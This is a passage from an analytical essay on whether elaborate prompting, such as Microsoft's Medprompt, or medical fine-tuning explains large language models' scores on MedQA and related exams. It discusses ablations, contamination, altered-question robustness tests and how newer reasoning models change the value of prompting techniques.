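(13.5 − 9.8) / 13.5 = 0.274

The 3.7-point lead means about 125 errors instead of 172. It is unlikely to be luck. If we treat the two scores as independent samples, the standard error of their difference is about 1.3 points, so the lead is nearly three times what chance would typically produce. A larger version of Medprompt, with 20 examples and 11 runs, scored 90.6%.

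### The gain for a single frozen model

The gain over GPT-4's own earlier score, from 81.4% to 90.2%, is harder to attribute to prompting because the two scores came from different versions of the model, though they are usually compared as if it had not changed. According to *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024), the 81.4% came from the first release of GPT-4, while Medprompt ran on GPT-4 Turbo, a version from November 2023. The 8.8-point gain therefore combines the effect of a better prompt with the effect of whatever OpenAI changed between the two versions.

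The baselines that Microsoft published alongside Medprompt, 81.7% with no examples and 83.9% with five random ones, are 2.8 and 2.5 points higher than the scores from March. Nori and colleagues label these baselines as prior work, but given the differences, they probably reran the old prompts on the new version of GPT-4. Their averages across the nine medical datasets support this, because they report that Medprompt gained 7.1 points over zero-shot prompting, while the zero-shot scores from March would make the gain 7.9.

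On that assumption, the 6.3-point gain over five random examples was measured on a single frozen model, which makes it a fairer figure than the 8.8-point gain. It equals about 80 more correct answers and 39% fewer errors. If the first release of GPT-4 had gained the same 6.3 points, it would have reached 87.7% and narrowly passed Med-PaLM 2. This is only an extrapolation, but it suggests that the new version widened the margin of victory and was not the only reason for the win.

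### What each component added

To find out where the gain came from, the Medprompt team added one component at a time and measured the MedQA score after each addition.

| Prompt | Score | Added |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 81.7 | |
| Five random examples | 83.9 | +2.2 |
| The same with GPT-4's written reasoning | 87.3 | +3.4 |
| Nearest examples in place of random ones | 88.4 | +1.1 |
| Five runs with shuffled options and a vote | 90.2 | +1.8 |

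The additions sum to the full 8.5 points. In their text, Nori and colleagues attribute 3.4 points to written reasoning, 2.2 to few-shot examples and 2.2 to shuffled ensembling. These add up to only 7.8, and the ensembling figure differs from the 1.8 in the table. The researchers probably measured ensembling up to the larger version of Medprompt, since 88.4 plus 2.2 is exactly 90.6. That version also used more examples, so 1.8 is the better figure for standard Medprompt. With that figure, the remaining 1.1 points come from retrieval, the search for similar examples, which the text does not list separately.

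The contributions in the table are less definite than they look, because each one depends on what was already in the prompt. *Small Model Syndrome*, an anonymous submission to a 2026 machine-learning conference, is an outside replication that tested the components of Medprompt on LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. On MedQA the model scored 47.4% with the question alone, 41.7% with five random examples, 64.0% with an instruction to reason, and 60.7% with both. The order in which the components are added can therefore change their measured contributions considerably. Adding the examples first lowers the score by 5.7 points, and adding reasoning then raises it by 19.1. In the reverse order, reasoning raises the score by 16.6 points and the examples then lower it by 3.3. Both orders end with the same prompt and the same total gain of 13.3 points.

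A Shapley value, from game theory, avoids dependence on any one order by averaging a component's contribution over all possible orders. For the small model, this gives (19.1 + 16.6) / 2 = 17.9 points for reasoning and (−5.7 − 3.3) / 2 = −4.5 for the examples. Nori and colleagues name this as the sounder method, but it would have required many more test runs, and they left it for later work. They call their own order subjective and ask readers to treat the individual figures as approximations. The small-model study is weak evidence about GPT-4, since it covers one much weaker model and describes its question set inconsistently, but it does suggest that Medprompt's components are not equally useful to every model.

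For GPT-4, the order of the component tests may have mattered most for written reasoning. In the March study, an instruction to think step by step brought no benefit on its own. The component tests introduced reasoning through worked examples, which added 3.4 points. If the team had started with the bare instruction, they might have given reasoning almost no credit and the examples much more. This is a guess, because the March experiment used a different exam and the older version of GPT-4.

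A separate test compared explanations written by Google's clinical experts with ones GPT-4 had written. With five fixed examples and no voting, GPT-4 scored 83.8% with the experts' explanations and 86.9% with its own, a difference of 3.1 points, or about 39 questions. Nori and colleagues suggest that the model's own explanations may suit its strengths and weaknesses better, or that the experts' explanations may contain assumptions that do not hold for every question.

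GPT-4 scored 83.9% with five random examples that had no explanations, practically the same as with five that had expert explanations. The paper does not make this comparison, and it is inexact because the examples differed, but the experts' explanations seem to have added nothing to GPT-4's score. They are short, and some are not very good. One question describes a bereaved woman who now checks her door lock five times and counts out exactly five pieces of toilet paper, and asks which neurotransmitter her medication should target. The expert explanation bases its answer, serotonin, on her sadness and poor appetite and never mentions the checking or counting.

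Medical quality probably doesn't explain the difference between the two sets, since GPT-4's longer explanation of the runner's ribs also contained an error. A simpler possibility is that long examples lead GPT-4 to write long answers, which let it do more computation. If so, most of the 3.4 points came from that computation and only a small part from medical instruction. The experiment cannot confirm this, because the explanations differ in author, length and content at once.

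### Held-out questions and other subjects

Averaged over the nine datasets, GPT-4 with Medprompt scored 90.6% on the questions Nori and colleagues used during design and 91.3% on the fifth of questions they held out. The held-out score was higher in six of the nine datasets. Some held-out portions are tiny (20 questions for genetics), so the slight advantage means nothing in itself. But the held-out score should have been lower if the designers had fitted the strategy to the design questions.

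The researchers then tested the finished strategy on eight exams outside the original collection. Six came from MMLU: electrical engineering, machine learning, philosophy, accounting, law and psychology. The other two contained questions in the style of the American licensing exam for nurses. On average, Medprompt beat zero-shot prompting by 7.3 points on these eight exams and by 7.1 points on the medical datasets.

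This is strong evidence that Medprompt's procedure is not specific to medicine, although the finished prompt changes with the subject. The software fills each prompt with solved questions similar to the one being asked, so a law question comes with law examples. The similarity of the two averages also affects how to interpret the medical result. If the same procedure adds about seven points in accounting and philosophy, it probably improves how GPT-4 works through exam questions in general, while the weights supply the knowledge of each subject. Nori and colleagues' phrase "deep specialist capabilities" therefore describes that knowledge better than it describes the improvement in scores.

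Microsoft later applied Medprompt to all 57 subjects of MMLU, where GPT-4 scored 89.1%. Raising the number of runs per question from five to 20 increased this only to 89.56%. An extended version, Medprompt+, which also uses simpler prompts and GPT-4's confidence in each answer, reached 90.10%, narrowly passing the 90.04% that Google had reported for Gemini Ultra. These results show that the strategy works broadly, but we can't tell how much it added because Microsoft's announcement includes no plain-prompt score on the full benchmark.

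### How much GPT-4 already had

Much of this evidence favours the view that prompting revealed capability GPT-4 already had. Nobody wrote medical instructions for Medprompt, and GPT-4 produced all the explanations in its examples. Written reasoning and voting, which mainly give the model more computation, account for 5.2 of the 8.5 points gained in the component tests. Shuffling the answer options also counters GPT-4's preference for certain positions, which has nothing to do with medicine, although the tests do not separate the effect of shuffling from that of voting.

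Random examples account for another 2.2 points. They were real exam questions with correct answers, so they could have taught GPT-4 some medicine, but five questions picked at random will rarely be relevant to the sixth. They more likely show what kind of answer the exam requires. The March study supports this, since examples chosen by clinicians did about as well as random ones on all four datasets where the team compared them, with small differences in both directions. The 1.1 points from choosing similar examples are the clearest case of task-specific help. On MedQA, that gain is 14 questions, few enough that chance may have contributed.

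A better argument for the task-engineering reading is that Medprompt, as published, cannot run without a large set of solved questions from the same kind of exam. For MedQA, this is much the same material that Google used for fine-tuning, but Microsoft put it in the prompt instead. Medprompt also uses the answer key to discard GPT-4's explanations that reach a wrong answer. If GPT-4 gets about 84% of the training questions right, then without this filter 58% of prompts would contain at least one wrong example among the five (1 − 0.84⁵ = 0.58). The reported tests don't show how much this would hurt accuracy, because they all kept the filter.

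The written reasoning and the five runs also make Medprompt more expensive. Nori and colleagues put the price of answering all of MedQA with GPT-4o, a cheaper successor to GPT-4, at about $50 using Medprompt and about $5 using a few-shot prompt. But any objection to GPT-4's extra computation applies more strongly to Med-PaLM 2, which used 44 calls.

The result is much weaker evidence about whether prompting is better than fine-tuning. PaLM 2 and GPT-4 are different base models with different training, and GPT-4 already led when both had the same simple examples. A fair test would compare a specialist with the model it was made from, as later studies did. The two methods can also be combined. *The Aloe Family Recipe for Open and Specialized Healthcare LLMs* (2025) describes a set of open models that their developers fine-tuned for medicine and then ran with a version of Medprompt, using 20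 runs per question and examples from the training sets of MedQA and MedMCQA. Nori and colleagues also expected that the two methods might work well together.

### Contamination and clinical use

Holding out questions does not protect against contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data, and Nori and colleagues acknowledge that this concern remains. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, so for the March study they had given the model part of a question and checked whether it could reproduce the rest almost word for word. GPT-4 did this for 17% of the items they tried from SQuAD, a well-known reading-comprehension benchmark, and for none of the official medical practice questions. But a model may have seen a question without being able to recite it. The practice questions were also behind a paywall, whereas MedQA is public.

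Singhal and colleagues at Google could search PaLM 2's training text directly. They found a long overlapping passage for only 12 of MedQA's 1,273 questions, though the share rose to 11% when they counted shorter passages. Med-PaLM 2 did slightly better on the overlapping questions in most datasets, but the difference was statistically significant only for MedMCQA. Contamination would not by itself explain why Medprompt beats a plain prompt, since it would tend to raise both scores. But the better prompt could be bringing out partly memorized answers rather than medical reasoning, and only testing with altered or new questions can distinguish the two.

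Nori and colleagues are also cautious about what the results mean for medical practice. Licensing exams test selected skills in people, mostly through multiple-choice questions, and do not cover the range of problems a clinician meets. The team did not try Medprompt on open-ended questions, where a simple majority vote would not work because the wording of answers varies. They warn that better prompts may reduce false statements in a model's output but make the remaining ones harder to notice. They also caution that nobody yet knows how tuning for top scores affects fairness between patient groups.

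Google had built Med-PaLM 2 partly for such open-ended questions. Physicians compared its answers to 1,066 health questions from the public with answers written by other physicians. They judged that Med-PaLM 2's answers reflected medical consensus better in 73% of cases and worse in 12%, but found inaccurate or irrelevant material in its answers more often. GPT-4 with Medprompt beat Med-PaLM 2's exam record, but the Medprompt study did not test it on open-ended questions.

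## Later tests of the medical result: matched models and altered questions

Comparing GPT-4 with Med-PaLM 2 did not show how much Google's medical fine-tuning had added, or whether the high-scoring models had partly memorized the exam questions. Later researchers compared medical models with the general models they were built from, and altered exam questions to see how much the scores changed.

### Specialists against their own base models

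A fair way to test a medical model is to compare it with its base model, the general model its developers started from. The two have the same architecture, size and earlier training, so any difference in score must come from the further training or from the prompts. Researchers need to choose the prompts carefully, because the best prompt for one model is often not the best for a closely related one.

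In *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) compared seven medical language models with their base models on 13 question datasets, including MedQA and nine medical subjects from MMLU. They chose a prompt separately for each model and dataset from 110 candidates, which combined eleven formats with ten sets of three solved examples. The formats changed the labels and layout but not the question. For the final test, they used the prompt that scored best on up to 500 validation questions. They counted a medical model as better only if its lead over its base model was statistically significant at the 95% level.

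The table converts their published percentages into numbers of datasets. Clinical-Camel has only 11 because its developers had trained it on MedQA questions.

| Medical model | Base model | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBioLLM-70B | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Meditron-70B | Llama-2-70B | 0 | 9 | 4 |
| Clinical-Camel-70B | Llama-2-70B | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | Llama-3-8B | 1 | 8 | 4 |
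| Meditron-7B | Llama-2-7B | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| BioMistral-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| BioMedGPT-LM-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| All | | 11 | 44 | 34 |

The medical models won 12% of the comparisons, tied 49% and lost 38%. Two medical models that also handle images did no better against their own base models.

The losses probably exaggerate the harm. When Jeong and colleagues restricted the models to outputting only an answer letter, the count changed to 10 wins, 66 ties and 13 losses, so many of the earlier losses seem to come from trouble giving a clean answer. The ties are also less informative than they look, because some MMLU subjects have only about 100 test questions, and a real gain of several points on so few questions can easily count as a tie.

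The most useful result for prompt engineering comes from a less careful version of the comparison. With no examples in the prompt, the medical models won 9.4% of the time under the fair procedure. When Jeong and colleagues gave both models the prompt chosen for the medical one and counted any lead as a win, the win rate rose to 70.5%. Part of that increase comes from the change in counting, since without ties two equally good models would each win about half the time. But 70.5% is well above half, and a reader who saw only that figure would conclude that medical training works.

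The fair procedure slightly favored the base models. When a medical model came with a recommended prompt format, the researchers kept that format and searched only over examples, so they had more prompts to choose from for its base model. This bias cannot explain much, because BioMistral had the best record even though its format was fixed.

### What the extra training contained

*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to ten medical language models and 22 text datasets, eight of which use real clinical notes. With no examples in the prompt, the medical models won 28% of the comparisons on clinical notes and lost 36%. But two of them won on most of the eight clinical-note datasets, Clinical-Camel-70B on seven and Med42-v1-70B on six, with gains of around 20 points on some.

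Both models come from Llama-2-70B, which was not trained to follow instructions, and their extra training included a lot of conversational text. They may simply have learned to do what a prompt asks. When the prompt contained three solved examples, Clinical-Camel did not beat Llama-2-70B on any of the three note datasets short enough to test this way, although these did not include the ones where it had gained most. Comparing the models with their shared base therefore measures the effect of all their extra training, of which medicine may be only a part.

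Jeong and colleagues also fine-tuned both models in each pair on each dataset's training questions. After this, the medical models still led by an average of 1.6 points on medical knowledge questions but had no consistent lead on clinical notes.

They conclude that general models may already have strong medical knowledge, and suggest this is because those models had probably been trained on much of PubMed, the database of biomedical research used to train most of the medical models. This supports part of the revealed-capability reading, that the knowledge is in the weights before anyone specializes the model. It does not show how much of that knowledge a better prompt brings out. The candidate prompts varied in format and examples but did not include written reasoning or voting, so the study did not test anything like Medprompt.

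The study also leaves out the kind of training that Google gave Med-PaLM 2, which consisted almost entirely of exam questions. The researchers excluded the Med42 models from the exam comparisons because those models had such training. Their result concerns training on more medical text and should not be extended to all medical fine-tuning.

### Newer specialists do better

Models from 2025 and 2026 fill part of this gap, and their results are more favorable to fine-tuning. The best-studied is MedGemma, which Google made from its open model Gemma 3. Google's *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) reports that the version with 27 billion parameters (weights) scored 87.7% on MedQA, against 74.9% for Gemma 3 at the same size. The higher score used test-time scaling, meaning extra computation while answering. Google had also trained MedGemma on 9,275 of MedQA's training questions and on answers from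 a larger, stronger general model, so the 12.8-point gain partly reflects training for this exam and learning from that model.

Google describes this last stage of training much as a defender of the revealed-capability reading would, saying that knowledge from the first stage "needs to be surfaced as capabilities". If that is right, fine-tuning can also reveal what a model already knows, and a specialist model's lead over its base model doesn't prove that the base model lacked the medical knowledge.

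Buskila (2026) ran the cleanest comparison in *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering*. The 4-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 and MedGemma answered all 1,273 MedQA test questions with the same prompt, which asked for an answer letter in a fixed format. Gemma scored 46.4% and MedGemma 53.3%. Only MedGemma was right on 231 questions and only Gemma on 144, a difference far too large for chance. However, Google's *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives a score of 64.4% for the same 4-billion-parameter MedGemma on the same test. Buskila used a compressed copy of the model and a different prompt, and together these changes lowered the score by 11 points, more than the fine-tuning had raised it.

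Buskila also put up to three passages of medical explanation into the prompt. Gemma's score rose by 0.9 points and MedGemma's fell by 1.9, but neither change was significant. So medical text in a prompt does not automatically raise a score, at least for small models on questions that require combining several findings. The effect seems to depend on the kind of task. *MedMeta* (2026) tested models on writing the conclusions of medical meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. MedGemma wrote better conclusions than Gemma when both relied on their own knowledge, but the difference was not significant when the prompt included source material. On this task, the source material apparently provided much of the benefit of fine-tuning, as expected under the task-engineering reading.

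*Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence, with tests of 61 models. It summarizes 19 benchmarks in a win rate, roughly how often a model outscores the others. MedGemma's 4-billion-parameter version raised its base model's win rate from 0.321 to 0.378, and the 27-billion-parameter version from 0.461 to 0.502. Baichuan-M3, a Chinese medical model, slightly trailed its base model on these benchmarks (0.598 against 0.603) but led on open-ended tasks (0.568 against 0.516). For AntAngelMed, another Chinese medical model, the paper reports a gain of 0.035 in its text but only 0.002 in a table. Warner and colleagues accepted correct answers in unexpected formats, which matters because medical models ignored formatting instructions more often than general ones.

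These results are fair evidence against reading the 2024 studies as proof that medical training is useless, but they don't settle whether a better prompt could have produced the same improvement. Google gave general models a medical persona because it sometimes helped, but none of the newer comparisons repeated Jeong and colleagues' separate search for each model's best prompt. Warner and colleagues, for example, used one shared prompt per benchmark.

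A medical model's lead over its base model can also be short-lived. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) reports relative gains of about 17% and 20% for two medically tuned models over their base models, but Qwen3-8B, a general model without medical tuning, had the best average in its comparison. On MedQA, the updated 4-billion-parameter MedGemma scored 69.1%, compared with 76.8% for a general Qwen model of the same size and 95.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, Google's much larger general model.

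The choice of measure can also affect how quickly a specialized model appears to improve. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026), Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues trained eight Qwen models further on German medical text and tested each at 18 points along the way. Another model judged their free-text answers against the original model's. These ratings reached 90% of their total gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens (units of text), while exam accuracy took 3.5 billion, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The early gains were mostly in clarity, helpfulness and engagement, and factual accuracy continued to improve later. A model's answers can therefore become clearer and more helpful before its medical knowledge improves, and a good prompt might have produced some of that early improvement.

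### Replacing the right answer

Altered questions instead test whether a model that scores well bases its answers on the medical facts in the question. They apply the behavioural test for coincidental success, in which the tester changes a fact that matters to the answer and checks whether the model's answer changes with it.

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, sampled 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". For example, if the right answer had been reassurance, a model now had to reject all the treatments that remained. A clinician checked the altered questions and confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of them. Six models answered both versions, using a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and included no solved examples.

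| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

The published table and text number the models differently, so the rows here follow the drops stated in the text. DeepSeek got 11 of the 68 questions wrong, six more than before, but Scimex's press summary, *AI may be good at parroting medical answers*, gives the total as six.

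Bedi and colleagues argue that a model which reasons through the medicine should score the same on both versions. The drops are large enough to show that a MedQA score overstates how reliably these models handle an unfamiliar form of the same case. They are weaker evidence about the cause, because a model that had memorized the original answer would fail in this way, but so would one that compares the options and chooses the best, which is what most exam questions require. Rejecting every option requires more confidence than ranking them. A model may also just avoid the phrase "none of the other answers". The experiment had no control for this, such as adding that phrase as a wrong option, and no human candidates took the altered test. The clinician's check also left out 32 of the 100 questions, presumably because another option was still defensible on many of them.

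The two models trained to reason at length before answering, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, had the smallest drops. This is consistent with the idea that extra computation helps a model work through a case, but these models also differ from the others in many other ways. With only 68 questions, the size of each drop is uncertain, and the 95% interval for Llama's drop runs from 27 to 51 points.

### Misleading details and reordered options

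Some members of the Medprompt team had already tested how a model handles altered exam questions. In *MedFuzz*, Ness, Matton and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 rewrite 1,181 MedQA questions to mislead another model without changing the correct answer. One question described a six-year-old with jaundice, anaemia and severe bone pain, and the model correctly chose sickle cell disease. It switched to haemoglobin C, a different blood disorder, after GPT-4 added that the family was poor, used herbal remedies and came from a region where haemoglobin C is common.

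GPT-4 had up to five attempts to alter each question so that the target model would get it wrong, and it could read that model's reasoning after every failure. Accuracy fell for all seven target models, which included four medical fine-tunes, but GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still scored about as well as the average human candidate, who scored 76.6%. The drop is a worst case, since real patient histories are not repeatedly revised to mislead the doctor. Some additions are also relevant evidence, such as the boy's sibling with an inherited blood disorder in the example, which a doctor would take into account. When Ness and colleagues compared a handful of successful attacks with harmless rewordings, only one had an effect clearly greater than chance.

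The mildest alteration is to reorder the answer options. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) reports that reordering the options on MedMCQA changed the small MedGemma's answer 59.1% of the time and lowered its accuracy by as much as 27.4 points. These figures need caution, because a drop of that size from the original 47.6% would leave the model below random guessing, and in another experiment in the same paper its answers agreed 70% of the time across orderings. Warner and colleagues found smaller effects in stronger models. On M-ARC, a small set of difficult medical questions, Grok 4's score varied by 11 points when the options were reshuffled and by 2 when the order stayed the same. For GPT-5.1 the figures were 5 and 3. Medprompt's shuffled voting targets order effects, and a vote over four orderings raised MedGemma's accuracy from 45.1% to 49.0%.

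### Whether the prompting gain survives

All these drops limit what an exam score shows, including the 90.2% that GPT-4 reached with Medprompt. They are evidence about the gain from prompting only if the same model answers both versions of the questions with both a simple and an elaborate prompt. Suppose a simple prompt scores 80% on the original questions and 60% on the altered ones. If the elaborate prompt scores 90% and 70%, the ten-point gain remains, and the prompt probably helps the model with the medicine. If it scores 90% and 60%, the gain depended on something the alteration removed, perhaps a partly memorized answer.

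No published study appears to have run this experiment with Medprompt. Bedi and colleagues used only step-by-step prompts. Ness and colleagues gave every model worked examples and asked for written reasoning. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026), which also tested models on altered questions, prompted all nine to reason step by step and used a stricter prompt for the medical models than for the general ones.

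Sadanandan and Behzadan compared ten prompting strategies, but only on questions with their options in the original order. Among the main strategies, the small MedGemma scored best with a direct question, at 47.6%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered this to 41.9%, and giving three solved examples lowered it to 35.7%. The drop with step-by-step reasoning may be partly an artefact, because they cut replies off after 256 tokens and marked any reply without a readable answer as wrong. Still, techniques that helped GPT-4 can evidently hurt a small specialist model.

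Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) came closest to running the missing experiment in *Knowing When to Abstain*. They made three altered versions of each question from MedQA and from AMBOSS, a private question bank: one with an added option to abstain, one with a key clinical detail removed, and one with both changes. Models answered with a plain prompt, with solved examples chosen by similarity as in Medprompt, and with step-by-step reasoning. Neither the solved examples nor the step-by-step reasoning made models noticeably better at abstaining when they should. Adding the option to abstain changed their behaviour far more than either technique did.

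This is evidence that elaborate prompts do not teach a model to recognize a question it cannot answer. It is much weaker evidence about whether a gain in accuracy carries over to the altered questions, because the original answer may no longer be correct once a key detail is removed. There was also little improvement to lose, since similar examples raised accuracy only modestly and step-by-step reasoning hardly raised it at all.

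## What happened when newer models were given the same prompts

In September 2024, ten months after Medprompt, OpenAI released o1-preview, which it had trained to write out hidden reasoning before each answer. The Medprompt team gave it a plain exam prompt with no examples, and it scored 96.0% on MedQA, whereas GPT-4 Turbo had needed the full Medprompt method to reach 90.2%. In a follow-up paper that November, Nori and colleagues concluded that models like o1-preview reduce the need for elaborate prompts, because training has begun to provide what those prompts used to provide.

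### o1-preview and the Medprompt techniques

On MedQA, the 5.8-point lead means o1-preview made about 51 errors, compared with 125 for GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt. It also cost less to run. Of the eight older medical datasets in the comparison, o1-preview scored higher on all but clinical knowledge, where GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt led by 2.2 points, or about six questions.

Medprompt still helped models without built-in reasoning. GPT-4o scored 84.4% on MedQA with a plain prompt and about 92% with Medprompt, a gain nearly as large as GPT-4 Turbo's.

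Nori and colleagues tested which techniques still worked on o1-preview, running each prompt three times because the model's answers vary from run to run. Adding five solved examples clearly lowered its MedQA score, and on the other benchmarks it mostly made little difference or lowered scores. A prompt that described the exam and told the model to think deeply helped slightly. Voting over several runs with the answer options shuffled helped on every benchmark, but five runs of o1-preview on MedQA cost about $500, ten times as much as GPT-4o with Medprompt.

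This pattern makes sense if the examples had mainly shown GPT-4 how to lay out its reasoning, which o1-preview did without them. Voting adds computation, and o1-preview could still benefit from that. The team also tested two other prompts. In the first, the user claimed to be in an emergency and wanted a fast answer. The second asked the model to take all the time it needed, and it produced more hidden reasoning and generally higher accuracy. Neither prompt contained medical information, so the wording affected the score by changing how much the model computed.

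### A licensing exam the models had not seen

To check that o1-preview had not memorized MedQA, Nori and colleagues built a new test from Japan's national medical licensing exam of February 2024, held after the model's training cutoff. They kept the 275 questions that had no images and a single correct answer, and left them in Japanese. The pass mark is about 80%. With a plain prompt, o1-preview scored 98.2% and GPT-4o scored 92.7%, so memorized questions cannot explain the newer model's lead on this test.

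On the Japanese exam, GPT-4 Turbo, which came out before anyone sat the exam, scored 92.7% with Medprompt, against 87.3% with five examples. The 5.4-point gain is close to the 6.3 points on MedQA, which suggests that Medprompt was not mainly bringing out memorized answers. This evidence is modest because the gain amounts to only 15 questions, and the published table doesn't make clear which version of GPT-4 produced the lower score.

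### The "Prompting Inversion"

A prompt can also stop helping because its instructions no longer suit the model. Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, tested three OpenAI models on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. One prompt contained only the question, and another added "Let's think step-by-step". The third, which Khan calls Sculpting, described the model as "a pure mathematical reasoning engine" and instructed it to use only the numbers and relationships in the problem, not outside common sense.

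| Model | Problems | Question only | Step by step | Sculpting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 86.0% | 91.0% | 93.0% |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 88.0% | 93.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5 | 1,317 | 94.0% | 96.4% | 94.0% |

Sculpting was the best prompt for both older models, but for GPT-5 it was no better than the bare question. Khan argues that the rules kept GPT-4o from making unwarranted assumptions but made GPT-5 too literal. In one problem, Ben's phone is "two times older" than a phone that is one year old. GPT-5 took this to mean two years old with the step-by-step prompt, as intended, but three with the Sculpting rules.

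Khan's study is small, with each prompt run once on one benchmark and one company's models. On GPT-4o, Sculpting beat the step-by-step prompt by only four questions, which could easily be chance. It is also unclear which model Khan tested as GPT-5, because the paper's version label is dated October 2024 and OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, according to *Performance of GPT-5 Frontier Models in Ophthalmology Question Answering* (2025). One of the paper's example problems also gives the wrong rule for the sequence 2, 3, 5, 8, 12. Adding each term's position to the previous term would make the second term 4, not 3.

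Asking GPT-5 to think step by step cut its errors from 79 to 48. A simple prompt still helped, so the results also don't support the paper's title.

### Asking for reasoning when a model already reasons

The broadest comparison, in *ReasonLab* (Preet, Lin and Patel, 2026), tested eight prompting techniques on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, including MedQA. On eight models running without built-in reasoning, a direct prompt averaged 48.3%. Five prompts that asked for reasoning raised the average by 3.9 to 4.7 points, and the differences among the five were too small to matter. On four open models that reason by default, the direct prompt averaged 70.8%, and the same five prompts all averaged within about half a point of that.

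This comparison is between different models, so it does not show how any one model changed over time. But Preet and colleagues also switched built-in reasoning on and off in the same model. For GPT-5.4, turning it on raised accuracy from 61.2% to 73.9%. For Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was only 2.1 points, perhaps because the model already wrote some reasoning in its visible replies. So reasoning can still substantially improve a recent model's accuracy, even where an instruction to reason adds nothing.

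Ariel and colleagues found the same distinction across their 29 open models. On competition mathematics, the gain from chain of thought over a forced direct answer rose by about 1.07 points for each extra point of baseline accuracy. When the models were merely asked to answer directly, the gain over that answer rose by only 0.03 points. On grade-school arithmetic, the better models gained more over forced direct answers and less over requested ones. Written reasoning therefore helped the stronger models more, but the instruction to reason could look less useful because many models reasoned without it.

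There is less evidence on the newest flagship models because Preet and colleagues tested commercial reasoning models such as GPT-5.4 only with the direct prompt. Ariel and colleagues tested Qwen4-Max, a very strong model, with its reasoning mode off. On 100 logic and language questions, it scored 8.0 points higher when told to work step by step than when asked for only the answer.

Solved examples are more likely to hurt performance. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, tested three small models on GSM8K. Mathstral, which its developer had trained for mathematics, scored 83.8% with only the question and at most 74.2% with worked examples from the benchmark's training set. With examples it had written itself, it scored up to 83.6%, so the drop seems to come from making it imitate someone else's style. Asking the model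 to think step by step added 2.3 points for Mathstral and 14.1 for Llama-3.1-8B, a general model. On one problem, Llama without this instruction gave a wrong answer, reached the right one while explaining, and then returned to the wrong one.

Examples can also appear to improve a model's arithmetic when they only teach it where to put its answer, as they did for the Qwen model in this study. Qwen scored 3.0% with one example and 81.1% with sixteen when the scoring program looked for answers in the benchmark's own format. When the researchers used a second prompt to extract the answers from the same solutions, the scores were 86.9% and 84.5%.

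### Smaller gains near the ceiling

A gain can shrink simply because there are fewer errors left to fix. A model that scores 60% can gain up to 40 points, but one that scores 96% can gain only 4. A fairer comparison across generations uses the share of errors that a prompt removes:

share of errors removed = (errors before − errors after) / errors before

In Khan's study, the step-by-step instruction removed 36% of the errors made by GPT-4o mini, 42% of those made by GPT-4o, and 39% of those made by GPT-5. It raised GPT-5's score by only 2.4 points, compared with 5 for each of the older models, because GPT-5 made fewer errors without it. The percentages for the older models are rough, since each comes from only 100 problems, but they give no sign that the instruction was less effective on GPT-5.

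The highest achievable score on a benchmark is often below 100%, because benchmarks contain mistakes. Google researchers had found wrong answer keys, missing information and ambiguous wording in a small but notable portion of MedQA, and Nori and colleagues suspect that o1-preview had reached the highest score the test allows. If, for example, 3% of the questions cannot be answered as the key requires, a model at 96% has only one point left to gain, so no prompt can raise its score much. Later scores are consistent with this suspicion, since the much newer Gemini 3 Pro and the best of Nananukul and Kejriwal's fourteen models both scored about 95%.

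In Preet and colleagues' study, reasoning models still got 29% of the questions wrong, so they had plenty of room to improve, but asking for reasoning didn't help. A ceiling therefore cannot explain the result. The instruction had lost its effect, most likely because the models were already reasoning without being asked.

Programming tasks also leave plenty of room for improvement. Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, compared older and newer models on 195 Python functions from real software projects. With a plain prompt, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o each solved about 42% of the tasks. Adding two examples of the desired behaviour helped GPT-3.5 solve about eight more tasks and GPT-4o about two more.

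This technique seems to help newer models less, but the other results don't follow the same pattern. A prompt with both correct and deliberately wrong explanations helped GPT-4o at least as much as it helped GPT-3.5. With plain examples, the older Qwen model solved about four fewer tasks and the newer one about two more. Rudyk and colleagues conclude that how a prompting technique's effect changes with newer models depends on the model family. Because the differences are only a few tasks, some of that variation may be due to chance.

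Prompts can still make a large difference where scores are low. In *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026), a reasoning prompt raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy from 10.2% to 42.7% at one level of a spatial task but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's by 15.6 points. At the hardest level, the prompt caused many models to break the required answer format, so a lower score there does not necessarily mean worse spatial reasoning.

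### What a newer model can tell us about an older one

If a newer model does without prompting what an older one did only with a good prompt, the older model may seem to have had the skill all along. On this view, the prompt brought out a behaviour that later training made the default.

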